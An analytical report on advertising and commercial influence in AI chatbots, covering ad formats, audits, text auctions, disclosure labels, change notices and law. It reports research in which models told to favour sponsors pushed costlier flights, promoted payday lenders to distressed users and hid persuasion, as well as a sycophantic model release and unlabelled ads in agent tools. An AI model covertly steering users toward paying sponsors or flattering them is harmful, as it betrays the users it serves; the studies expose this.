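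OpenAI has since used that freedom. In September it began testing Sponsored Agents, which let users who click an advert start a conversation with an agent sponsored by the advertiser (OpenAI, *Reimagining advertising with AI*). In October, OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) introduced picture adverts that appear while ChatGPT is generating an image. Neither format breaks the promise as worded, provided a sponsored agent's replies don't count as ChatGPT's answers. But users may find that distinction harder to keep in mind when the agent answers in the same app and in much the same style.

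Anyone with an eligible account can check whether OpenAI labels its adverts and keeps them apart from the text of the response. Lurie and colleagues did so in a 2026 audit and found that ChatGPT's adverts appeared below the response and separate from it. In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) write that they know of no other audit that covers adverts in a real chatbot.

Checking whether advertising has influenced the text is much harder. Separate code makes an advert unlikely to leak into an answer by accident, but it would not stop a company from training its answering model on data about which conversations earn the most money, or from having its chatbot suggest more purchases to create openings for adverts. There is no public evidence that OpenAI does either. Training on revenue data would clearly break its promise, but suggesting more purchases might not, since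 no advertiser would have influenced any particular answer.

OpenAI lets free users turn off adverts in exchange for fewer daily messages (*Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). To test whether advertising affects answers, an auditor could ask the same shopping questions from free accounts with and without adverts, and compare how often advertisers' products come up. This assumes that both groups get the same model, and it would miss any bias that OpenAI had built into everyone's answers. To look for that bias, the auditor could check whether ChatGPT's recommendations of a brand increase after the brand starts advertising, compared with its recommendations of similar brands that don't advertise.

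Either test would need a lot of answers. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of 1,536 responses to product questions from ChatGPT, Gemini and Google Search, found that the recommended products often changed when the same question was repeated. If ChatGPT normally recommends a brand in 20% of its answers, an auditor would need about 1,090 answers from each group to detect a rise to 25%, by the sample-size formula used earlier for falls in accuracy. The answers would have to come from the app, because ChatGPT's app and API shared only 12% of their source websites on average for the same question.

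The audit also found that ChatGPT expressed a first-person preference in 79% of the responses that recommended products, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for Google's AI Overviews. If commercial bias ever entered ChatGPT's answers, many users would read it as something like a friend's opinion.

OpenAI reported in March that adverts had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed the adverts. It did not publish the figures. Even if they are accurate, they are weak evidence that the answers are independent of advertising, because people don't lose trust over an influence they haven't noticed.

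### Access and its price

OpenAI's main argument for adverts is that they let it offer more to people who can't afford a subscription or don't want one. Users can turn the adverts off in exchange for fewer messages. Free users gained unlimited text chats in 2026, which fits the argument, but advertising may not be the main reason. Those chats run on a small, cheap model, and adverts bring in much less than free answers cost in 2025.

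The argument that adverts widen access is strongest in countries where $20 a month is a large share of income. It is weaker for Go subscribers, who pay and still see adverts, although the adverts may help keep the plan cheap.

*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) records that Anthropic, by contrast, has said Claude will remain free of adverts. Under this policy, users will see no sponsored links beside their conversations and no product placements they haven't asked for, and advertisers will not influence Claude's responses. The ban on sponsored links is the main difference from OpenAI's policy, because it excludes even labelled adverts placed well away from the answer.

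The case for going that far rests on incentives. Somebody who asks a chatbot how to sleep better may need to drink less coffee, but nobody pays to advertise that, while mattress companies do pay to advertise mattresses. A company funded by subscriptions has no reason to prefer either answer, but one that sells adverts earns more when the conversation turns to mattresses. It may resist that incentive for years, but it has to do so every time it changes the product.

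In February, Anthropic ran Super Bowl commercials that showed adverts presented as a chatbot's own advice. The commercials were unfair to OpenAI, whose adverts don't work that way. Altman replied that OpenAI would never run adverts like those because its users would reject them. He is probably right that users would reject obvious adverts, but they are much less likely to notice a slight bias in a chatbot's product recommendations.

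Anthropic also gives up less than OpenAI would by refusing adverts, because its business depends much less on consumers. This makes Anthropic's promise easier to keep, so it is weaker evidence of what Anthropic would do in OpenAI's place.

### Google, Microsoft and Meta

The same paper compared the published policies of several AI products in May 2026. The table shows the policies at that time, and ChatGPT has since added the formats described above.

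| Product | Adverts | Position |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, free version and Go | Yes | Below the answer |
| Microsoft Copilot | Yes | Below the answer |
| Google AI Overviews | Yes | Above, below and in some markets within the overview |
| Meta AI | None disclosed | Not applicable |
| Claude | No | Not applicable |

Microsoft chooses each advert in Copilot based on the whole conversation, and adds an "ad voice", a short text that explains how the advert relates to the chat. This may help users see why they are getting the advert, but it also means that Microsoft uses the chatbot's own interface to argue that the advert is relevant.

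Google goes furthest in mixing adverts with answers. In some markets, adverts can appear inside AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries shown with Google's search results. Google chooses these adverts through its existing auctions, so businesses that already advertise on search are eligible. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google extended the adverts to AI Overviews on desktop computers in May 2025 and to 11 more countries by December.

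Meta's official documents disclose no paid placement in Meta AI's chats and no advertiser influence on its responses, but the lack of disclosure is weaker than a promise that neither exists. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Perplexity, like OpenAI, keeps its adverts separate from its answers.

### Adverts inside the answer

A user can ignore an advert below an answer, but advertising inside the answer is harder to ignore. A company could add a sentence about a sponsor's product, with or without a label. It could also let payment determine which products the chatbot mentions or how warmly it describes them, in which case the answer would contain no separate advert to label.

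Such changes would barely affect scores on accuracy tests. In *Ads that Talk Back*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) instructed language models to serve adverts while answering questions, and the models' scores fell by only about 2% on certain benchmarks. Users may not notice the adverts. Citing the same paper, Pouryousef and colleagues report that people often failed to recognise adverts in chatbot answers even when the answers included a disclosure.

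Ai and colleagues studied where people prefer an advert to appear. They matched each of 258 conversations with an advert and made four versions, placing the advert before the answer, early in it, late in it, or after it, without changing the answer. People compared the versions in pairs, once with the advert marked as sponsored and once without the mark, and made more than 18,000 judgements. The researchers converted the judgements into a score for each position. The four scores add up to 1, so 0.25 for each would mean no preference.

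| Position of the advert | Overall preference, labelled | Overall preference, unlabelled |
|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.176 | 0.132 |
| Late in the answer | 0.252 | 0.352 |
| After the answer | 0.364 | 0.281 |

People preferred labelled adverts to come after the answer, and said they would be most likely to click on them there. On this evidence, a company that labels its adverts has little reason to move them into the text, and ChatGPT's present layout looks sensible for both users and OpenAI.

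Without the label, people preferred an advert worked into the later part of the answer, where it read more smoothly. A company that relied on such preferences could end up hiding its adverts better. Real users might behave differently, because the participants knew from the questions that each version contained an advert, and they had to choose which one they would click.

The team also asked eight leading AI models to make the same comparisons. Even the most consistent model gave inconsistent judgements in about a quarter of cases when the two versions swapped places. Companies often use AI models to rate answers, but this evidence suggests they would need people to judge how an advert affects an answer.

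### Auctions for the text itself

Some researchers have designed auctions in which advertisers bid for influence over the wording of a chatbot's answer, and Ai and colleagues describe several of them. In a design by Duetting and colleagues, each advertiser has its own language model, and its bid affects which token comes next. Soumalias and colleagues combine the advertisers' preferences over whole responses. In a third approach, from Xu and colleagues, the chatbot writes the answer first and the advert is inserted separately, so bids don't depend on the particular response.

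Any auction over the text needs a way to protect the user, and the obvious one is to count the quality of the answer alongside the money. A simple version, built from standard auction theory, gives each possible reply the score

S = b + λQ,

where b is the advertiser's bid in cents, Q is the quality of the reply for the user, and λ (lambda) is what the company treats a point of quality as worth, also in cents. The reply with the highest score wins. If S′ is the best score among the other replies, the winning advertiser pays

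p = S′ − λQ,

which is the lowest bid that would still have matched the runner-up.

Suppose somebody asks for running shoes, and the company can choose between three replies. All the numbers are invented.

| Reply | Bid | Quality | Score if λ = 0.5 | Score if λ = 1 | Score if λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best advice, no advertiser | 0 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
| Good shoe from advertiser A | 8 | 9 | 12.5 | 17 | 98 |
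| Poor shoe from advertiser B | 11 | 5 | 13.5 | 16 | 61 |

If λ is 1, the good shoe wins and A pays 16 − 9 = 7 cents. If B had not taken part, A would have paid 10 − 9 = 1 cent, which equals the value placed on the quality the user lost. The design makes advertisers pay for the harm they do to the answer, but the payment goes to the company, not the user.

If the company halves λ to 0.5, the poor shoe wins, the quality of the reply falls from 9 to 5, and the company's revenue rises from 7 cents to 10. Users would see no change in the layout or the number of adverts. The best advice wins only at a very high λ, and the company then earns nothing from the reply.

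The design also needs a good way to measure Q. A company that used thumbs-up ratings would have all the problems of tuning for approval. OpenAI's rule that bids never affect the text gives up any useful suggestions such an auction might produce, but it is harder to weaken gradually because there is no λ to lower.

### Models told to favour a sponsor

A company can sell influence over answers without an auction by writing an instruction in the system prompt. Wu and colleagues tested this on 23 models in *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (2026), and most recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative.

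Maier and colleagues repeated the experiments on ten open-weight models and two of OpenAI's older ones, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. In the main experiment, the system prompt made the model a booking assistant for a site with three sponsoring airlines and included a gentle instruction to favour them. A user wanted to fly to Mumbai, and the model could choose between two flights on similar schedules, a sponsored one at $1,200 to $1,500 and an unsponsored one at $500 to $700.

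The open models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of 1,000 trials, and the OpenAI models did so in 53.0% of 200. Rates for individual models ranged from 17% to 81%. These figures depend on the judge, an AI model called GPT-4o, which classified what each reply recommended. With a different judge, the rate for the open models was 71% on the same replies.

In a second experiment, the user asked to book with an airline that wasn't a sponsor. GPT-4o brought up a sponsored alternative in 79 of 100 trials, and in 71% of those it did not clearly disclose the sponsorship.

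Whether the models complied depended partly on the user's wealth. When Maier and colleagues varied that wealth, GPT-3.5 Turbo recommended the expensive flight to people with $500 in 10% to 15% of trials and to people with $200,000 in 88% to 93%. Raising the site's commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate by at most seven percentage points. The recommendations seem to have depended on what the user could afford and very little on how much the site would earn. Poorer users were usually spared the expensive flight, but in this experiment wealthier users had nothing to gain from it either.

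The models showed almost none of that restraint in the most troubling experiment. The system prompt told a general assistant to promote its sponsors, which were payday lenders (companies that make short-term loans at very high interest), and the user described being in financial distress. The open models promoted the lenders in 958 of 1,000 trials, and the OpenAI models did so in all 200.

These last counts come from a keyword search, which counted a reply as promotion if it named one of the lenders or used a phrase such as "payday loan", even if it warned the user against payday loans. Maier and colleagues read 30 replies and estimated that such mistakes added less than 2%. But 30 replies are too few to establish that, because the true rate could be as high as about 10% even if none of the 30 was a mistake. Promotion would still be very common at that rate.

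The age of the OpenAI models matters more. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o are several generations behind the models in ChatGPT today, and newer ones may behave better. In a related test, the system prompt asked the model to promote study tools to a user with a maths problem the model could solve itself. GPT-3.5 Turbo promoted the tools in 58 of 100 trials and GPT-4o in 4. Wu and colleagues found rates near zero for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini. Most of the open models Maier and colleagues tested are recent but small.

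Above all, the researchers had instructed all these models to favour the sponsors. The experiments show that a company could make a chatbot do this with a few sentences in a system prompt. They are not evidence that ChatGPT favours sponsors, and OpenAI has promised that it does not. The results apply more directly to businesses that build their own assistants on another company's model. A travel site could write a similar instruction today, and AI companies' promises about their own chatbots would not obviously cover it.

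Maier and colleagues also tried four short requests that a user could add to the question about flights.

| Request added by the user | Sponsored flight recommended, open models | Sponsored flight recommended, OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
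| List the flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

Asking for a table worked better than anything the researchers tried from the company's side. Telling GPT-4o in the system prompt to serve only the customer reduced its rate from 45% to 26%, while asking for a table brought it to zero.

The paper presents this as the effect of asking for a neutral table, but the request also included an instruction to choose the cheapest acceptable flight. The sponsored flight was always more expensive, so a model that followed the request could hardly recommend it. The experiment doesn't show how well a table would work alone, or for products where price isn't the main concern. It also gave the model both flights, whereas a real assistant searches for the options itself, and a table can't help if it omits the cheaper flight.

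Still, while the finding is useful to anyone who knows what they want from a purchase and thinks to say so, it offers little to someone in financial distress who turns to a chatbot and doesn't know that the lender it suggests has paid for the placement.

### Adverts for AI agents

AI agents increasingly search and shop on people's behalf using outside tools, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting a model to other services. An agent looking for headphones might query a shopping service's MCP server and get back a list of products. If the server's owner has put adverts in the list, the model reads them along with everything else, and the user sees only what the model passes on.

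In November 2026 Pouryousef and colleagues searched for adverts aimed at AI agents. They found 101,363 MCP servers that anyone could connect to, and evidence of adverts on 579 of them (0.57%). Among 122,656 software packages that people can run on their own computers, 52 contained adverts. Advertising to agents is still rare, although the true numbers are probably higher because many servers require a login and the team could test only some of the tools on the others.

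Where chatbot answers contain advertising, it is mostly hidden. Researchers checked 6,499 adverts for five kinds of disclosure, including a label, the advertiser's name and why the advert was selected. Only 9.3% had an explicit label, and 42.2% had none of the five. Nearly two-thirds of the links concealed where they led. Many of the adverts were affiliate links, which pay the server's owner a commission when somebody buys. Some may point to products the server would have listed anyway, so a missing label doesn't always mean a worse recommendation.

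The tools also showed substantially different adverts when users asked to buy something than when they asked about the same subject in general, but each tool's amount of disclosure stayed the same.

Pouryousef and colleagues review controlled experiments in which agents were less likely to choose an item marked "Sponsored", although the effect was weaker when the agent was told it worked for a booking platform. An MCP server owner may therefore sell more by leaving off the label. The team also found that owners usually insert the adverts themselves, so rules that applied only to advertising networks would miss most of them. The team proposes adding a standard field to MCP results that states who paid for an item and where its link leads. The agent's software could then show this directly to the user, whether or not the model mentioned it.

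A chatbot company could keep its own promise of answer independence and still pass on paid influence. If ChatGPT or Claude consults an outside tool that favours whoever pays the tool's owner, the chatbot's answer may favour them too, even though the chatbot company has sold no influence over the answer and may not know that anyone has paid.

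## Telling users about adverts, model changes and aims

An obvious remedy for hidden influence and hidden cuts is to make companies disclose them. A company could tell users when somebody has paid for what they are reading, when it has changed the model or its settings, or what it has tuned the chatbot to achieve. Experiments on whether such notices help have had mixed results. People often miss them, and many who read them follow the chatbot's advice anyway.

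### Labels on adverts

A full notice beside an advert might read: "Advert. Company A paid for this. You are seeing it because you asked about running shoes. The payment did not affect the answer above." Users can see whether the label is there, and Company A's accounts would show that it paid. Only the chatbot's owner knows why its system chose the advert. An auditor would have to compare thousands of answers to test the claim that payment did not affect the answer.

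Much of the evidence on labels comes from native advertising, which means adverts that look like the articles around them. In *Going Native*, Wojdynski and Evans (2016) showed people news pages that included a labelled native advert. The label's wording and position varied across 12 versions, according to FIPP's *Consumers can’t tell native ads from editorial content*. The University of Georgia's *Despite growth, native advertising is still difficult for consumers to recognize* reported that only 17 of 242 participants, or 7%, recognised the native advert as advertising.

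People were seven times more likely to recognise the advert when it was labelled "advertising" or "sponsored content" than "brand voice" or "presented by", according to Netimperative. If half the participants saw each pair of wordings, roughly 12% recognised it under the first pair and 2% under the second, so most readers did not recognise it even with the clearer labels. Eye-tracking showed that 40% of readers noticed a label at the top of the article, 60% at the bottom and 90% in a box in the middle.

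Publishers have a reason to keep their labels weak, because readers who recognised the advert generally thought worse of it. Amazeen and Muddiman, in *Saving Media or Trading on Trust*, also found that it was hard to get readers to recognise adverts, and that those who did thought worse of the publisher too. Online publishers lost more goodwill than long-established ones.

Labels inside chatbot answers have done little better. Tang and colleagues gave 179 people a chatbot with no adverts, unlabelled adverts or labelled adverts. Of the about 60 people who saw the labelled version, 49% noticed no adverts, though with so small a group the true share could be anywhere from 36% to 62%. Participants rated answers with unlabelled adverts as more credible and helpful than answers without adverts, but found the chatbot less trustworthy when it disclosed the adverts. Very few clicked on the label for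 more information. Several asked the chatbot about the adverts instead, which suggests that, for disclosure to be useful, the chatbot should also answer such questions truthfully.

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested whether a label changes what people choose in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. Each of the 2,012 participants picked an ebook using either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five leading models. The researchers had chosen a fifth of the books at random to be sponsored, so someone choosing blindly would pick a sponsored one about 20% of the time. A participant's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that really were promoted, or zero if they noticed no promotion.

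| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

People chose sponsored products 5.7 percentage points less often with the warning and labels, but this difference could be due to chance. The published margins of error allow for anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of one. The experiment therefore shows that labels left most of the persuasion in place, not that they are useless. Salvi and colleagues also ran the labelled version a few weeks after the unlabelled one, with different participants.

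The weak result may be due to how the chatbots persuaded people. They praised the sponsored books, but the tactics most strongly associated with success were adding caveats about the other books and describing them flatly. A label on the sponsored book does not warn readers that the chatbot is playing down the others.

Participants may not have lost much, since the sponsored books were no worse than the others. In every version, participants were about equally likely to keep their book instead of taking a $1 bonus. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, about 5% of participants in each persuasion group changed their minds and took the money. The share was just as large among people who had already seen the labels, so they had evidently not learned everything they wanted to know from them.

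### When disclosure makes advice worse

A disclosure can also affect the person giving the advice. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked people to estimate the value of a jar of coins they had seen only briefly. Each got a suggestion from an adviser who had examined the jar more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, and others earned more when it was high.

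Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those paid for high estimates suggested about $20 if their conflict of interest stayed secret and about $24 if the recipient knew about it. Recipients discounted the advice, but too little to offset the extra exaggeration. The researchers proposed that advisers may exaggerate to counter the discount they expect, and may also feel that giving fair warning entitles them to exaggerate more.

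A language model probably doesn't feel licensed in that way. The models in the ebook experiment used much the same tactics with labels as without them, except that some presented the sponsorship itself as a sign of the book's quality. But a company's managers might react as the advisers did and allow stronger selling once a label is in place.

Labels can have a more useful effect on where companies put their adverts. Ai and colleagues found that people prefer labelled adverts after the answer and say they are most likely to click on them there. Without labels, people liked adverts best late in the answer, but that position scored only 0.199 for likely clicks, against 0.325 for adverts after the answer, so pleasing users conflicts with getting clicks. A duty to label adverts therefore gives companies a commercial reason to keep them out of the answer, even if many users never read the label.

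### Influence with nowhere to put a label

*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* argues that labels work best for separate adverts and become less useful as commercial influence spreads. It distinguishes four things that a payment could change.

| What the payment changes | Example | Where a label could go |
|---|---|---|
| Which product appears | The answer names a particular running shoe | On the product |
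| How the answer frames the problem | Supplement makers pay for tiredness to be treated as a vitamin deficiency | On the whole answer, at best |
| What happens next | An agent looks for hotels on Expedia and never checks Booking.com | In a record of the agent's steps |
| What the user comes to prefer | The chatbot favours one brand for months | On no single answer |

The paper defines commercial influence as how much a payment changes the probability that the chatbot recommends something. If a chatbot recommends a brand in 20 of every 100 relevant answers without payment and in 30 with it, the influence is 10 percentage points. But 20 of those 30 answers would probably have recommended the brand anyway, and nobody can tell which 10 resulted from the payment. Labelling all 30 would mark many honest recommendations as paid, and labelling none would hide the influence.

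A more useful notice would give the total effect of payments, such as "Payments from this brand raised how often we recommend it from 20% to 30% this quarter." To measure this, the company would need to run a version of the chatbot without the payments, and an auditor would need access to both versions. The company and the auditor would also have to agree on what an unpaid answer looks like, which is hard because answers vary with chance and the wording of the question.

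Most evidence on paid framing and steering comes from demonstrations that they are possible, not from products on sale. The closest real case is the adverts that Pouryousef and colleagues found in tools for AI agents. Most were unlabelled, but each was a separate item in a list and so could have carried a label.

### A notice for changed models

When Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort in March 2026, users could tell that something had changed but had trouble working out what. A change notice would help them most if it gave the old and new values side by side. The sample notice below is for an imaginary coding assistant, and its numbers are invented.

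| Change of 4 March, 10:00 UTC | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Plans affected | – | All paid plans |
| Model version | 4.2, build 118 | No change |
| Default reasoning effort | High | Medium |
| System prompt | Version 61 | No change |
| Conversation memory | 200,000 tokens | No change |
| Usage limit | 160 messages per three hours | No change |
| Model used after the limit | 4.2 mini | No change |
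| Hard programming tasks solved | 1,600 of 2,000 (80%) | 1,560 of 2,000 (78%) |
| Individual tasks that changed | – | 120 lost, 80 gained |
| Typical wait | 40 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Computing cost per answer | 100 | 60 |
| Reason | – | Shorter waits and lower costs |
| How to undo it | – | Settings, Effort, High |

Readers can use the counts of lost and gained tasks to work out how certain the fall is. The margin of error here is about 1.4 points either way, so the true fall is probably between 0.6 and 3.4 points. The row on computing cost matters because changes that make a model faster usually also save the company money, and without that row the company could mention only the speed.

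Outsiders could verify some rows much more easily than others. Any subscriber can count how many messages they can send before reaching the limit. Researchers can detect a changed model through its programming interface, though less easily in an app. An outside laboratory could repeat the programming tests if the company gave it access, preferably using private questions that the company could not train on. The reason for the change is almost impossible to verify without internal documents. If the company also kept a dated public log that it could not quietly edit, researchers who detected a change missing from the log could at least show that it was incomplete.

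Such a notice would have helped with only some of the declines in 2026. When Claude Code's default was lowered, it would have told users on the first day what had changed and how to reverse it. Most might have stayed on medium anyway, as they did even after Anthropic added startup notices, but the programmers who complained could have switched back.

Anthropic's April word limits are a harder case. The company's tests had found no loss at the time, so an honest notice would have reported no change in scores. Users would have learned of the change only from the system-prompt row. This is a good reason to list every deliberate change to the settings as well as its measured effects.

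A company can't announce a bug it doesn't know about. When OpenAI accidentally lowered ChatGPT's Extended thinking level in January, a notice based on the company's intentions would have wrongly listed Extended as unchanged. Even that false entry might have helped, because a subscriber who timed the answers could have pointed out the discrepancy. OpenAI took 25 days to find the mistake and might have found it sooner.

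A workable rule might require a notice when a company replaces a model, lowers a default or a limit, edits the system prompt for everyone, or finds a drop in its own test results that is too large to be chance. Companies could reasonably object to announcing every change, because they make too many small ones. They might also worry that users who read about a cut will start to notice failures that were always there. That is likely, since complaints about chatbots tend to rise after any publicised release, but without notices users have to guess what has changed, as they already do.

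### Saying what a chatbot is trying to do

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, found that a notice about a chatbot's aims can work. They had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy with a chatbot that argued for it on behalf of a campaign. Some participants saw no notice, and some saw a prominent label saying the content was AI-generated. Others saw that label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its goal.

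| Notice | Average shift towards the policy, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label, aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

At least 98% of participants in every group knew that they were talking to a chatbot, so the AI label gave them almost no new information. The instructions were more informative and roughly halved the persuasion. Participants who read them also argued back more and supported stronger penalties for the campaign. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cannot tell which part of the notice caused these effects, which might fade once people have seen it many times.

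A warning about flattery was much less effective. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, asked 2,610 people to discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that always took their side. One version of a warning banner said that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and another added that this can harm relationships and well-being.

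Both warnings made people trust the chatbot slightly less and feel less inclined to use it again. Neither reliably changed how strongly people believed they were right or how willing they were to repair the relationship. A small benefit remains possible, because the results are consistent with a reduction of up to 0.20 standard deviations in people's belief that they were right. The team had decided beforehand that an effect of 0.15 standard deviations would be large enough to matter.

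The two experiments differ in several ways, so they don't establish why only one notice worked. The campaign's notice may have worked because it quoted a specific instruction that applied to the conversation people were about to have, whereas people can easily read "may agree with you" as a warning for somebody else. People may also find it easier to resist an argument about a policy than reassurance about their own behaviour.

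A notice about engagement should therefore say what the company did. For the sycophantic version of GPT-4o in April 2025, it might have read: "We chose this version partly because test users rated it higher and came back more often. Some expert testers thought its tone was off. We did not test it for flattery." Judging by the evidence from Ibrahim and colleagues, this notice would probably not have protected many users mid-conversation. But journalists and researchers would have known on launch day what to test, and OpenAI might have hesitated to release the model with that notice.

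Notices like this are the hardest to verify. The campaign's chatbot had written instructions that could be quoted, but a tendency to flatter can emerge from thousands of small training updates without anyone writing it down. Only internal test results, release decisions and the people involved could show which measures the company used. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit. Salvi and colleagues go further for shopping chatbots, suggesting independent audits of system prompts or a mandatory separation between recommending products and selling them.

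### What the law requires for adverts

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it includes a false statement or omission that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that affects their choices. In its guide *Native Advertising* (2015), the FTC explains how its staff apply this rule to adverts that resemble other content. An advert that people can't recognise as an advert is deceptive even if all its claims about the product are true.

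Under the guide, a label works if consumers recognise the advert. The guide recommends "Ad" or "Advertisement" and warns that "Promoted" is ambiguous. Companies should improve a label if a significant minority of reasonable consumers miss it. Half of the participants in Tang and colleagues' study missed the label, so it would clearly need improving. The guide also recommends placing labels close to the headline, although Wojdynski and Evans found that readers were least likely to notice them at the top.

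In one of the guide's examples, which is close to a paid recommendation in a chatbot, a magazine article on running mistakes recommends the sponsor's shoes. The article needs a label because readers would take the recommendation for the journalist's own opinion. In another example, a shoe company pays for an article about holiday destinations that doesn't promote its shoes. That article needs no label because it doesn't count as an advert. An industry that paid a chatbot company to frame a question in the industry's favour, without naming a product, might try to rely on the same distinction. The guide is informal advice, so a court would have to decide whether the distinction applies.

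The European Union has more detailed rules. Its Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans companies from hiding the commercial purpose of what they publish. Since 2022 it has specifically banned search results that don't disclose paid adverts or payments for a higher ranking. A chatbot that listed sponsored flights first without saying so would probably break the directive, although the 2022 ban refers to search results rather than conversations.

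The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to identify each advert, say on whose behalf it appears and who paid for it, and explain the main reasons a particular user is seeing it. That is close to the full notice described above. But the Act defines an online platform as a service that stores information from its users and spreads it to the public, and a private conversation with a chatbot doesn't fit that definition very well.

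Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires that people be told they are talking to an AI where this isn't obvious. An amendment passed that summer delayed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, but not this duty. The duty doesn't cover adverts, engagement or quality, and the experiments suggest that the notice it requires has little effect on how much a chatbot influences people. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr would prefer something closer to the EU's rules on political adverts, which require the sponsor's name and an explanation of any targeting.

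### What the law requires for engagement

California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, but not to those used only for purposes such as customer service. Operators must say that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might think it was human, and must have a procedure for responding to suicidal users. When they know a user is a minor, they must also remind that user at least every three hours to take a break.

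The reminder is the only part of the law that deals directly with time spent. An earlier draft would have stopped operators from using unpredictable rewards to increase engagement, but lawmakers removed this ban before passing the bill. The final law does not require companies to disclose that they have tuned a chatbot to keep people talking. Mills (2026) notes in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* that users harmed by a violation can sue the operator without waiting for a regulator. New York and Connecticut have also passed companion-chatbot laws.

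The AI Act bans companies from using deceptive or purposely manipulative techniques that distort people's decisions in ways likely to cause significant harm. This ban could cover an extreme companion app, but is unlikely to cover a chatbot that ends its answers with a teaser.

The FTC has asked companies for much more information about engagement than they must give their users. In September 2025 it began an inquiry into companion chatbots at seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Character.AI's owner. Its *Order to File a Special Report* requires monthly figures for active users and session length, and any plans to make people chat more often or for longer. It also covers paid content in the chatbot's answers, the dates of each model, and when the main features changed.

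A company would have to answer nearly every question in this section, but only to the FTC, which cannot publish confidential answers unless they are combined or anonymised. The inquiry has no specific law-enforcement purpose, and the law firm DLA Piper (2025) warned that such studies often take years to produce a public report. In September 2026, CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reported a further FTC investigation, prompted by broader concerns about AI's dangers.

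### Whether a silent drop in quality is legal

None of the laws described so far was written for a chatbot that gets worse without its users being told. In the United States, a company that sold access to one model and secretly supplied another would be making a false statement, and the FTC could act. If the company had promised only "our best model for everyday tasks" and then lowered the reasoning effort, the case would be much weaker, because the FTC would have to show that the company had left out something important enough to affect people's choices.

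The EU's Digital Content Directive fits better, although it is seldom mentioned in debates about AI. It has applied since 2022 and covers digital services supplied to consumers over time. A company that changes such a service beyond what is needed to keep it up to standard must have a valid reason in the contract, charge nothing extra and tell the customer clearly. If the change more than slightly harms the customer's use of the service, the company must normally give advance notice, and the customer can cancel free of charge within 30 days. The directive can also cover free services when the company uses personal data provided by the user for purposes beyond providing the service, such as advertising.

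| Law | Adverts | Engagement | Silent drop in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Federal Trade Commission Act | Yes | Only if deceptive or unfair | Only if it breaks a promise or hides something material |
| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Yes | Only if it distorts a commercial decision | Possibly, as a misleading omission |
| EU Digital Services Act | Yes, on online platforms | Bans manipulative design on online platforms | No |
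| EU AI Act, Article 50 | No | No | No |
| California's SB 243 | No | Break reminders for minors | No |
| EU Digital Content Directive | No | No | Yes, for consumers |

All six are in force. On a plain reading, the Digital Content Directive would require OpenAI to tell European subscribers when it deliberately shortens ChatGPT's thinking time. It is less certain whether a court would consider the effect more than minor, and a two-percentage-point fall in a test score might not qualify. The directive doesn't require companies to publish test scores, so a company could comply by announcing "faster responses" without mentioning any drop in quality. The directive also protects only people acting outside their trade or profession, which would exclude many of the programmers who noticed that Claude Code had got worse.

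## Disclosing business metrics to investors and regulators

A notice to users describes one advert or one change, so it would not show that a company had gradually doubled its advertising over a year, or that it had judged every new version of its chatbot by how many people came back the next day. The company's managers track these things on internal dashboards. Tim O'Reilly, a technology publisher, the economists Ilan Strauss and Mariana Mazzucato, and several colleagues want companies to report such operating metrics regularly, for each product line, alongside their financial accounts, mainly for investors and regulators.

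### The argument from accounting

In *One Year Later*, O'Reilly (2025) bases the idea of disclosing business metrics on the history of accounting. After the stock market crash of 1929, the American Institute of Accountants, a private body, proposed the term "generally accepted accounting principles". It standardised methods that businesses had already developed over centuries to control their own finances. Laws passed in 1933 and 1934 then required companies that sold shares to the public to register with the government and report truthfully in a standard format, but Congress left the details to the accountants.

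O'Reilly concludes that AI regulation should start with the measures companies already use. Since these figures already exist, reporting them should cost little. Companies also have a reason to keep them accurate, because they rely on them to make decisions. Companies would publish some of the figures and show others only to auditors, who already see confidential financial information. Investors and lenders would study the published figures for their own purposes, so the government would not have to do all the monitoring.

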